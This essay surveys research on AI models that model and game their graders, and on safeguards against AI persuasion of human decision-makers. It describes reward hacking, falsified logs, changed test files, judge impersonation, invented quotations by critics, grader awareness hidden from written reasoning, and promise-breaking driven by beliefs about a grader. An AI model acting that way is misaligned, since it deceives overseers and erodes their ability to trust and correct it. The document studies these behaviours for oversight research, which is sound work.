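Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model*, from 2025, has room for both positions. As a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains it, the model starts from *cognitive patterns*, the parts of an AI's processing that drive what it does. A pattern leads to actions during training, and the actions affect whether that pattern still influences the AI's behaviour after release. The model asks which patterns do most to bring about their own survival, and the post describes three candidates:

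- *Fitness-seekers* want influence after release for its own sake, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want that influence because it would give them power to pursue some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* pursue a patchwork of smaller aims that happen to do well in training, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering users.

If there is a single best way to behave in training, the best versions of all three kinds of proposer behave identically there. The official could receive the same plan from a proposer that wants her approval, one that hopes to stay in use until it can steer contracts to a favoured firm, or one that has a set of habits about tone and trams. On this account, the critics are right that selection for reward doesn't show that a model wants reward, but a model that does want it can be among the top performers, as Cotra expects.

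A kludge and a fitness-seeker would differ outside training. If an official's tastes were unlike any earlier rater's, a kludge would probably carry on as before, while a capable fitness-seeker would have a reason to find out what she rewards. The post makes the same point about models that exploit flaws in their tests. A model that is really aiming for reward will look for new ways to get it, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue strategies very different from anything in its training.

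These categories describe motives, so they don't correspond exactly to whether an AI models its selector. A fitness-seeker needs at least a rough idea of what selects it. A kludge doesn't need one, but one of its smaller aims might be to please the current user, and doing that well could require a detailed model of the user.

Training behaviour alone can't separate the three types, so we need to consider other factors to judge which is most likely. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders thinks the most likely type wants reward within the current episode, roughly the stretch of activity that the training signal covers, because reinforcement learning favours it. But a model might already care about what happens after the episode when reinforcement learning begins, and this disposition could survive where the pressure against it is weak.

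Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take its close relatives seriously. One of these is a model that wants developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. For such a proposer, the most important selector might be the manager who decides which version to release. The proposer might flatter the official only because the manager reads her ratings. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes fitness-seekers as safer than schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern.

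The behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges might be the main source of AI motives. The paper also predicts that motives will keep changing after release as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other. A proposer that started as a kludge might review its past successes, notice that the plans with trams had been chosen, and begin to plan around the official's fondness for them, even if no rating had ever rewarded such reasoning.

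## Do current models act on beliefs about their graders?

In one test, a user asked an experimental OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, then answered 4.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give this as an example of *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They picked the transcript by hand, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is. It also doesn't establish that the model's written reasoning produced the answer.

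### What models write about their graders

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to collect. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examine part of the training of o3, the persuader in the MindGames experiments. This part used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training.

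In tabletop games, a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. For example, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another scenario, its reasoning included guesses about how a program might score its reply, and described the situation as both an evaluation and a training environment. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is wrong or doesn't settle whether the model is being evaluated or trained.

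The best-known number in the post is for a narrower measure, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was probably in an alignment test. On alignment tests, this share rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over the run, although the run included no alignment environments. On ability tests, it stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broad sense rose on both kinds of test.

In a scenario called Log Falsification, an agent has recorded values above a permitted threshold and can avoid penalties by falsifying them. Metagaming increased steadily in this scenario while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the rise there does not seem to come from models writing more and therefore mentioning more things.

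The model's incentives mattered too. In one scenario, the model learned that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. It reasoned about the evaluation more and more over the course of training, but this increase did not occur when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. The model also began to search its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there, and this behavior is harder to dismiss than its written reasoning.

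More metagaming did not mean worse behaviour overall. In a scenario about a survey that an oversight board would check, the model considered a growing range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare.

OpenAI then gave the model alignment training and released it. The effect on metagaming varied a great deal:

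- In the impossible coding task, where the temptation is to claim success, it barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of samples.
- In the scenario where high scores block deployment, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.
- In Log Falsification, it nearly disappeared, falling from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent.

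In the last result, the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing about the grader while still taking it into account. Both explanations fit its better behaviour, because a model that had worked out what the alignment grader rewarded would also behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model might learn a small correction to its guess about the grader more easily than a new motive. They say they are still working on a way to tell the two apart.

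Explicit metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with its coding assistant and in about 0.03 per cent of assistant turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic.

Those numbers cover only reasoning that a model writes down. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) from the same o3 run on scenarios designed to reveal reward-seeking. Between 30 and 32 per cent of transcripts contained written reasoning about a grader, but 39 to 42 per cent ended in an action aimed at one. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model did what a grader would reward without mentioning the grader.

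### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has looked for unspoken awareness inside its models and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

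Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) gives much more detail. Its main tool is a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns the network's internal activity at a single token into a short English description. For each episode in a set of coding environments, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from the model's output, decoded the activity at each one, and checked the descriptions for references to grading. A Claude model then reviewed the episode and judged whether it showed unspoken awareness of grading in the tested model.

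The reviewer also sorted the awareness into two kinds. *Nominal* awareness is passive, meaning the decoded text only notes that a grader exists. *Exploitative* awareness means the text describes the model considering how the grader will interpret its actions. A student who knows that an essay will be graded has nominal awareness, while one who adds a quotation because this professor likes quotations has exploitative awareness.

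Most of the awareness was passive. The exploitative kind appeared almost only in environments that Anthropic had already classed as high-risk, meaning that a model could score higher there by exploiting a language-model grader. In one transcript, a code repository's history contained a finished solution, and the task did not forbid the model to consult it. The model used the solution and presented a choice it had copied as sensible engineering. At that point the decoded text referred to "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

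The decoder can hallucinate such a phrase, and Anthropic cautions that the decoder's output, taken alone, shows only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. Sampling many tokens makes a false mention more likely. If the decoder wrongly mentioned a grader at one token in a hundred, and its errors were independent, about 40 per cent of episodes would contain at least one false mention among 50 tokens. The second review should catch many of these, but the reviewer also sees a summary of the training environment, which might make a reference to grading seem more believable than it should.

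Anthropic therefore checked the decoder against a simpler method. It recorded the model's activity at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of longer versions, which added that the assistant was in training and that someone would grade its work. The difference between the recordings gives a direction that should correspond to grader awareness. Activity lay further along this direction in the high-risk environments than elsewhere, and within those environments it lay further along in the episodes that the decoder had flagged than in the others.

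A third method, sparse autoencoders, yielded no usable features for grader awareness, though it had revealed features for reward-model errors in Haiku. Anthropic thinks its autoencoders may lack such features, or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

Passive and exploitative awareness both increased during training in the high-risk environments, but passive awareness increased more. The number of episodes flagged by a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also increased, although it flagged far fewer. Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differed from the final Mythos 5 in important ways.

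### Does the awareness change anything?

When Anthropic suppressed the directions for grader awareness during tasks from the high-risk environments, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, with the largest drop when Anthropic suppressed the direction most specific to exploiting a language-model judge.

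These habits are a very pure form of appeal because they make work look better to a judge without improving the code. The result is therefore closer to the official's problem than most evidence about coding models. The model's tendency to present its work attractively seems to depend at least partly on an internal representation of someone or something judging it.

Suppression changed the presentation of solutions much more than their content, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's everyday internal use of the model. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became rarer but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must have encouraged the habits as well.

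The experiment also suppressed the idea of a judge rather than changing what the model thinks the judge wants. It therefore can't distinguish a model that has worked out what pleases this judge from one that puts on good behavior out of habit at any sign of grading. Only the first would have the kind of selector model that matters for targeted persuasion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows that a model's written reasoning about graders need not become more common during reinforcement learning. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 look for such reasoning in Mythos 5.1's training episodes, excluding cases where the prompt mentioned a grader. Most of the long coding episodes already contained it at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly constant afterwards. Something earlier in the model's development must have produced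 it, possibly pretraining on text about how companies train AI, though this is a guess.

In environments about alignment and helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the rate was only about 5 per cent at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying there because it could undermine oversight. In most of the flagged episodes, Anthropic does not think the model was gaming anything. On a large set of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06 per cent of episodes, less than any earlier Claude model in the comparison, though it attempted to cheat much more often. A model can evidently think about its grader most of the time and still rarely earn reward by deceiving it.

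*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this line of work. It argues that monitors of written reasoning miss whatever the model doesn't write, and that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It also points out that many of the evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay claims that the methods don't justify the confidence of some of the verdicts, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

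The decoding in the Mythos 5 card partly answers the first objection, and Anthropic agrees there that spontaneous remarks understate a model's awareness of being tested. The objection about evaluators remains, because a Claude model reviewed the decoded text for Mythos 5 and another judged the written reasoning of Mythos 5.1. The probes depend less on such judgements, but when Anthropic measured awareness of *evaluation* with the decoder, with probes and by asking the model afterwards, the three measures were only weakly correlated. Anthropic says they may capture different aspects of awareness, or some of them may be noisy or flawed.

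### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI came closest to running the belief-change test. They kept the task the same and changed what the model believed its grader wanted.

The researchers trained models on synthetic documents, as Marks and colleagues had done with Haiku. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models are suspicious of such statements. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code the way the users supposedly liked. The synthetic documents described what various parties reward or prefer but never how AI models respond, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers also left out the kind of tag that had kept what Haiku read somewhat separate from how it behaved.

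An early version of the experiment was flawed. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that favoured one style of programming. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns about a grader's taste could similarly infer that users endorse that taste, and follow it in order to serve them. Its behaviour would then change with its belief about the grader even though it was not seeking the grader's approval.

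To prevent this, the final method always sets another authority against the grader. Call the grader *G*, the other authority *D*, and some feature of the output *f*. For example, *f* might be a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and its opposite ¬*f* an explicit loop. One copy of the model reads that *G* wants *f* and *D* wants ¬*f*. Another copy reads the reverse. Then, as the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, puts it,

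grader gap = rate<sub>*f*</sub>(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants ¬*f*) − rate<sub>*f*</sub>(*G* wants ¬*f*, *D* wants *f*)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the other authority has more influence. A gap of zero is ambiguous, because it can come from a model that gives both equal weight or from one that ignores both.

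When averaging over many tests, the full paper converts each rate *R* to its log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), so that changes in features that are nearly always or nearly never present don't look negligible. For example, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent is only one percentage point, but it roughly doubles the odds.

The researchers set the grader against the worldwide community of people who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and European law. European law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to favor it. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested the choice of quotation marks and the handling of errors. None of these style choices has a correct answer, so a preference for one side can't simply reflect an attempt to write better code.

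### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If the model had become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general, those gaps should have been affected too, so neither change alone explains the result.

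The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on a set of more realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma. Ten of the 14 evaluations were alignment-themed tasks that the researchers included because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average may therefore overstate the growth on routine work.

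Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The new documents described tasks that a constraint made impossible to complete honestly. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the opposite. The researchers then tested the copies with a scenario in which a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a tool that it needs to finish the job.

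| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. In Log Falsification, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

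The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect. The model then kept its promise nearly every time, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task done. The late checkpoint's honest behaviour therefore depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

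The documents also made honesty more prominent in general. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is why the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than before in both conditions. The test also resembled the situations in the documents, which probably made the new beliefs easier to apply than they would be in unfamiliar work.

### Checks on models with known motives

To check whether the method would find a gap in the grader's favour in every model, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

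The researchers attribute this to the model, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well, though it had moved towards the user compared with the original. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and it means a modest gap on an unknown model is hard to interpret.

The other check used models from another group, Redwood Research, which had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where changing the test files earned reward. Both had learned to do so. On short Python problems with comprehensions as the feature, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The larger increase for gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's impression that it had learned to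 reward hack more strongly.

The documents never mentioned test files. A narrow habit of changing tests would not make a model's behavior depend on whether the grader likes comprehensions, so the models seem to have learned something broader about satisfying graders. This resembles the result with Haiku's held-out errors, except that the training that made these models reward hackers did not include a list of their grader's weaknesses.

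### Objections to the method

The most basic objection is that training on 20 million tokens of invented documents creates a new model, which may not behave like the original in other respects. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the two broadly on unrelated tasks. They reply that the documents contain no demonstrations of behaviour, and that the method detected known properties of the models in the two checks. This reply is fair for large differences between models but weaker for the exact size of a gap.

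Another concern is that the documents about graders might be more convincing than those about users or leadership. The researchers matched them in length, number and tone, but can't rule out a difference they didn't consider. They argue that such a difference could bias the gap at a single checkpoint, but couldn't explain why the gap grew across checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

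That argument assumes that the documents affect every checkpoint in the same way. A model that has been graded more might recall facts about graders more easily. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint mentioned that the grader wanted single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double ones. The researchers considered several similar explanations, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and judged none of them adequate. If selective recall did contribute, the late checkpoint would still be acting on a belief about its grader, but some of the gap would reflect which belief it recalled rather than which authority it preferred to obey.

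The method also needed extensive adjustment to work reliably, so a small gap on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to implant the belief. Models may eventually notice that someone has implanted a belief, although the researchers found no clear sign of this in these tests.

The evidence for a rise comes from one training run and from checkpoints with no safety training. Released models have had safety training, which might strengthen the influence of users and developers but might also teach a model more about what graders like. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b suggests that the tendency persists in released models, but doesn't show how much it changed before release.

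### From automated graders to people

Some behaviour outside these experiments suggests the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

In nearly all of this work, though, the grader is a program that runs tests, checks the form of an answer, or applies a scoring rule, so no one is persuaded. The supervisor who hears the broken promise is a character in a scenario. The language-model judges in Anthropic's high-risk environments are the closest to an audience, and the habits they rewarded were rather mild.

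An automated grader is also an easier target than the official. It scores a huge number of episodes during training, so a model can benefit repeatedly from even a rough idea of what such programs reward, whereas the official reads twenty plans and chooses one. The documents in the contrastive experiments stated the grader's preferences plainly, but a proposer would have to infer the official's from a few clues, the part of the task that o3 did so badly at in MindGames. A model might be extremely sensitive to its beliefs about graders and still have few accurate beliefs about the official.

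The comparisons with users don't fill this gap. They show that the late o3 checkpoints gave a grader's taste more weight than users' taste, but not how much users' taste mattered by itself. They also don't show what the model would do if it thought a person was its grader, which might be a natural mistake for a proposer whose plans go to an official for approval.

The same method could test this. One copy of a proposer would read that officials approve plans with short cost sections while their councils want full accounts, and another copy would read the reverse. If the first copy cut the maintenance bill from its plans and the second included it, the proposer would be acting on a belief about the person who chooses. Human readers would still have to judge whether the shorter plans were persuasive and whether those plans were worse.

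## Do the two failures need different safeguards?

Without such a test, a council can't tell whether a bad plan won because it happened to appeal to the official or because the proposer understood what would appeal to her. The two causes need different safeguards. If the appeal was accidental, the official can choose more cautiously. But a proposer that models her can adjust to her caution, so the council also has to limit what the proposer learns about her or have someone argue against its plans.

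### Choosing more cautiously

The easiest repair is to discount each rating by the share of its variation that comes from appeal. With an appeal variance of 4, a rating of 3 becomes an expected merit of 0.6. This gives the official a more realistic figure to compare with doing nothing, but dividing every rating by five leaves the plans in the same order. The discount changes which plan she prefers only if some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose a vague plan for an interchange gets a 3 and a clearly budgeted plan for bus lanes gets a 2. If appeal has a variance of 4 among vague plans and 1 among clear ones, the discounted scores are 0.6 and 1.0, so the bus lanes rank higher.

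A proposer that adapts to her can make the vague plan look like the easily judged kind by adding a budget table and a precedent from another city. It can also make every draft more appealing. Because the discount compares each plan with the average of past drafts, adding two points of appeal to every draft raises each plan's estimated merit by 0.4 without improving any plan.

She could also compare fewer drafts, which makes her less likely to meet a wildly misleading one. If merit and appeal are independent and normally distributed, this is a poor choice, because the winning draft loses merit along with appeal. It makes more sense when the highest ratings mostly reflect error. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies how to oversee AI systems, found both situations in 2026 when a weaker model chose among solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing from up to 20 solutions raised accuracy by about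 20 percentage points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems. The experiment covered only 28 questions. Comparing fewer drafts also does not protect her from a proposer that can write a persuasive plan at the first attempt.

In *quantilization*, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the research institute MIRI, the agent keeps all the drafts, ranks them by estimated value, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* instead of always choosing the best. No draft becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before selection, so if an unselected draft does harm *H* on average, the selected one does at most *H*/*q* on average.

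The table compares three ways of choosing, with an appeal variance of 4. The last column concerns the one-in-a-million draft that would completely bypass the official's judgement.

| Way of choosing | Expected merit | Expected appeal | Chance of choosing the rare draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 16 in a million |
| Best of 4 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 4 in a million |
| Random choice from the top 4 of 16 | 0.54 | 2.15 | 4 in a million |

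The random choice protects her from the rare draft as well as reading only four drafts does, and gives her a little more merit. She still loses about a third of the merit she would get from the best of sixteen, so the random choice is worthwhile only if the rare draft would do a lot of damage.

The guarantee depends on what the proposer ordinarily writes. If it knows that the official never opens appendices and it hides the maintenance bill there in all sixteen drafts, choosing randomly among the top four can't help her. *H* is then large before she selects anything.

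Of these repairs, only better information improves the winning plan. If independent cost estimates cut the variance of appeal from 4 to 1, the expected merit of the winner among sixteen plans rises from 0.79 to 1.25. Such estimates also work against a proposer that models the selector, as long as they come from someone other than the proposer. But people may not use such information well when an AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight, concludes that it is hard to give useful help to judges who can see the output of a system that is usually but not always correct.

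### Hiding the selector

To stop a proposer from tailoring plans to the official, the council can remove her name, department and past decisions from the request. But the proposer still needs to know the scheme's budget and aims, which reveal something about the person who set them.

As with the savings and grandeur pitches, hiding which official will decide lowers the proposer's chance of approval only slightly when most officials respond to the same pitch, but much more when they are evenly split.

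The main objection is that pretraining already supplies a general model of people. A language model was trained on plenty of advice on how to impress a committee, and can apply it without the official's name. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that general tricks work in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They gave 369 people written debates between two AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used one of four devices: extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. The devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself.

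Nobody tailored these devices to the readers, so hiding the readers' identities would have made no difference. The researchers did screen the debates, keeping a manipulated one only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Tricks selected for their effect on AI judges therefore seem to have also worked on people the writer knew nothing about.

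Personal profiles also produced only a small gain in persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations. Together, these findings suggest that withholding information about the individual often removes the less useful part of a persuader's knowledge.

### Varying the selectors

The council could also use a panel. If a trick has a 30 per cent chance of working on each official, independently of the others, it wins over a majority of a five-person panel only 16 per cent of the time. But if the chance is 70 per cent, it wins a majority 84 per cent of the time, so the panel is worse than a single official. A panel therefore protects against uncommon weaknesses but makes common ones easier to exploit, and the common ones are also those a proposer can learn about from pretraining.

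Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of judges on debates about little-known technologies. With weighted voting, the accuracy of human groups rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. No way of combining weaker AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even when more judges were added. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so adding more judges of the same kind may not help much.

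Varying the selectors on a panel can backfire if the proposer trains on their ratings, because the proposer then gains more from telling them apart. A developer who rotates raters therefore also has to hide from the proposer which rater is on duty.

### Limiting what approval can teach

The strictest limit is never to train the proposer on the official's verdicts. The proposer then can't learn her taste for trams from her ratings, though it keeps whatever it learned from earlier raters. Filtering the training data is a weaker measure. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, the model still talked users out of their trips despite the filtering.

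A less drastic option still trains on approval but restricts what it can reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for the rewards that come after it. A model can therefore learn to do something now because it will make a later evaluation easier to pass. Their method, whose name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, changes what each step earns:

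ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, regardless of how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the reward was lower and the code was better. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

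The second setting is closer to persuasion. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

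In the third setting, a simple simulated agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the game ended once a camera detected a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

This removes an important incentive for a proposer that deals with the official over months. It would have no reason to send her a gloomy memo in March so that she approves an expensive plan in June. The recommender that polarized its users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would also lose its reason to spend a quarter of the session on articles that earned few clicks.

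MONA gives much less protection to an official who reads twenty plans in one afternoon. Farquhar and colleagues state that it can't stop undesired behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as sycophancy. In their formal analysis, the model has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. It could, for instance, make a rater believe that the action will turn out well.

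Judging a plan by its results, the obvious remedy for misleading appeal, brought back the earlier problem. When the researchers scored each rewritten application by the decision a frozen model then made, the writer again learned to hide nationality in its tone. They therefore recommend that developers base approval on how good a step looks beforehand and deal with single-step tricks by other means.

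### When an opponent answers back

The remedies so far are meant to weaken persuasion, but hearing someone equally persuasive argue the other side might also help the official. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known early support. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Each debater defended one of two answers, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after advice from a single model assigned to one answer, and 60 per cent without help.

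The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by best-of-*n* selection. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard two debaters and less accurate when they heard a single adviser. Selection strengthened the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one in debates, but strengthened the wrong case more when there was only one adviser. Both effects also appeared with AI judges whose preferences had played no part in the selection.

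The comparison may have been unfair to single advisers. According to a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in earlier work agreed with a single adviser about 90 per cent of the time. But *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better calibrated judge and still found a benefit from debate.

People also seem to need an opposing debater to judge claims well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates improved people's accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while one-sided advice reduced it by 1.3 per cent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems were equally persuasive for true and false claims when listeners had little confidence in their own answer. Arguing for a true claim helped AI persuaders less than it helped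 human ones.

Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast when people judged alone. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a single adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above chance. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

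Liu and colleagues' result shows that an opponent's presence isn't a sufficient safeguard. However, they rewrote only the side that used the device, so the opponent's rebuttal still answered the plain version and never pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. The experiment shows that a rebuttal doesn't cancel a trick it leaves unmentioned, but it didn't test rebuttals that expose the trick. Readers who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for other readers, which suggests that exposure might help.

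Critics also have to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

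Training puts more pressure on these arrangements. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker, frozen model as its judge. When only the judge assessed its answers, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers 30 per cent of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

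In the other version, the same model also trained as a critic, which won whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, against 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when the reward came from an answer key. The higher peak is a small gain, and it matters more that accuracy stayed near the peak, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

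But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this behavior by default, and they limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the stronger judge.

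These were mathematics problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may be much worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions of value, and a traffic plan is partly a question of value. A critic would help the official most if it had better information about construction costs than she has and she checked what it told her. If the council trained the critic on her verdicts, the training would also reward it for learning that she likes trams.
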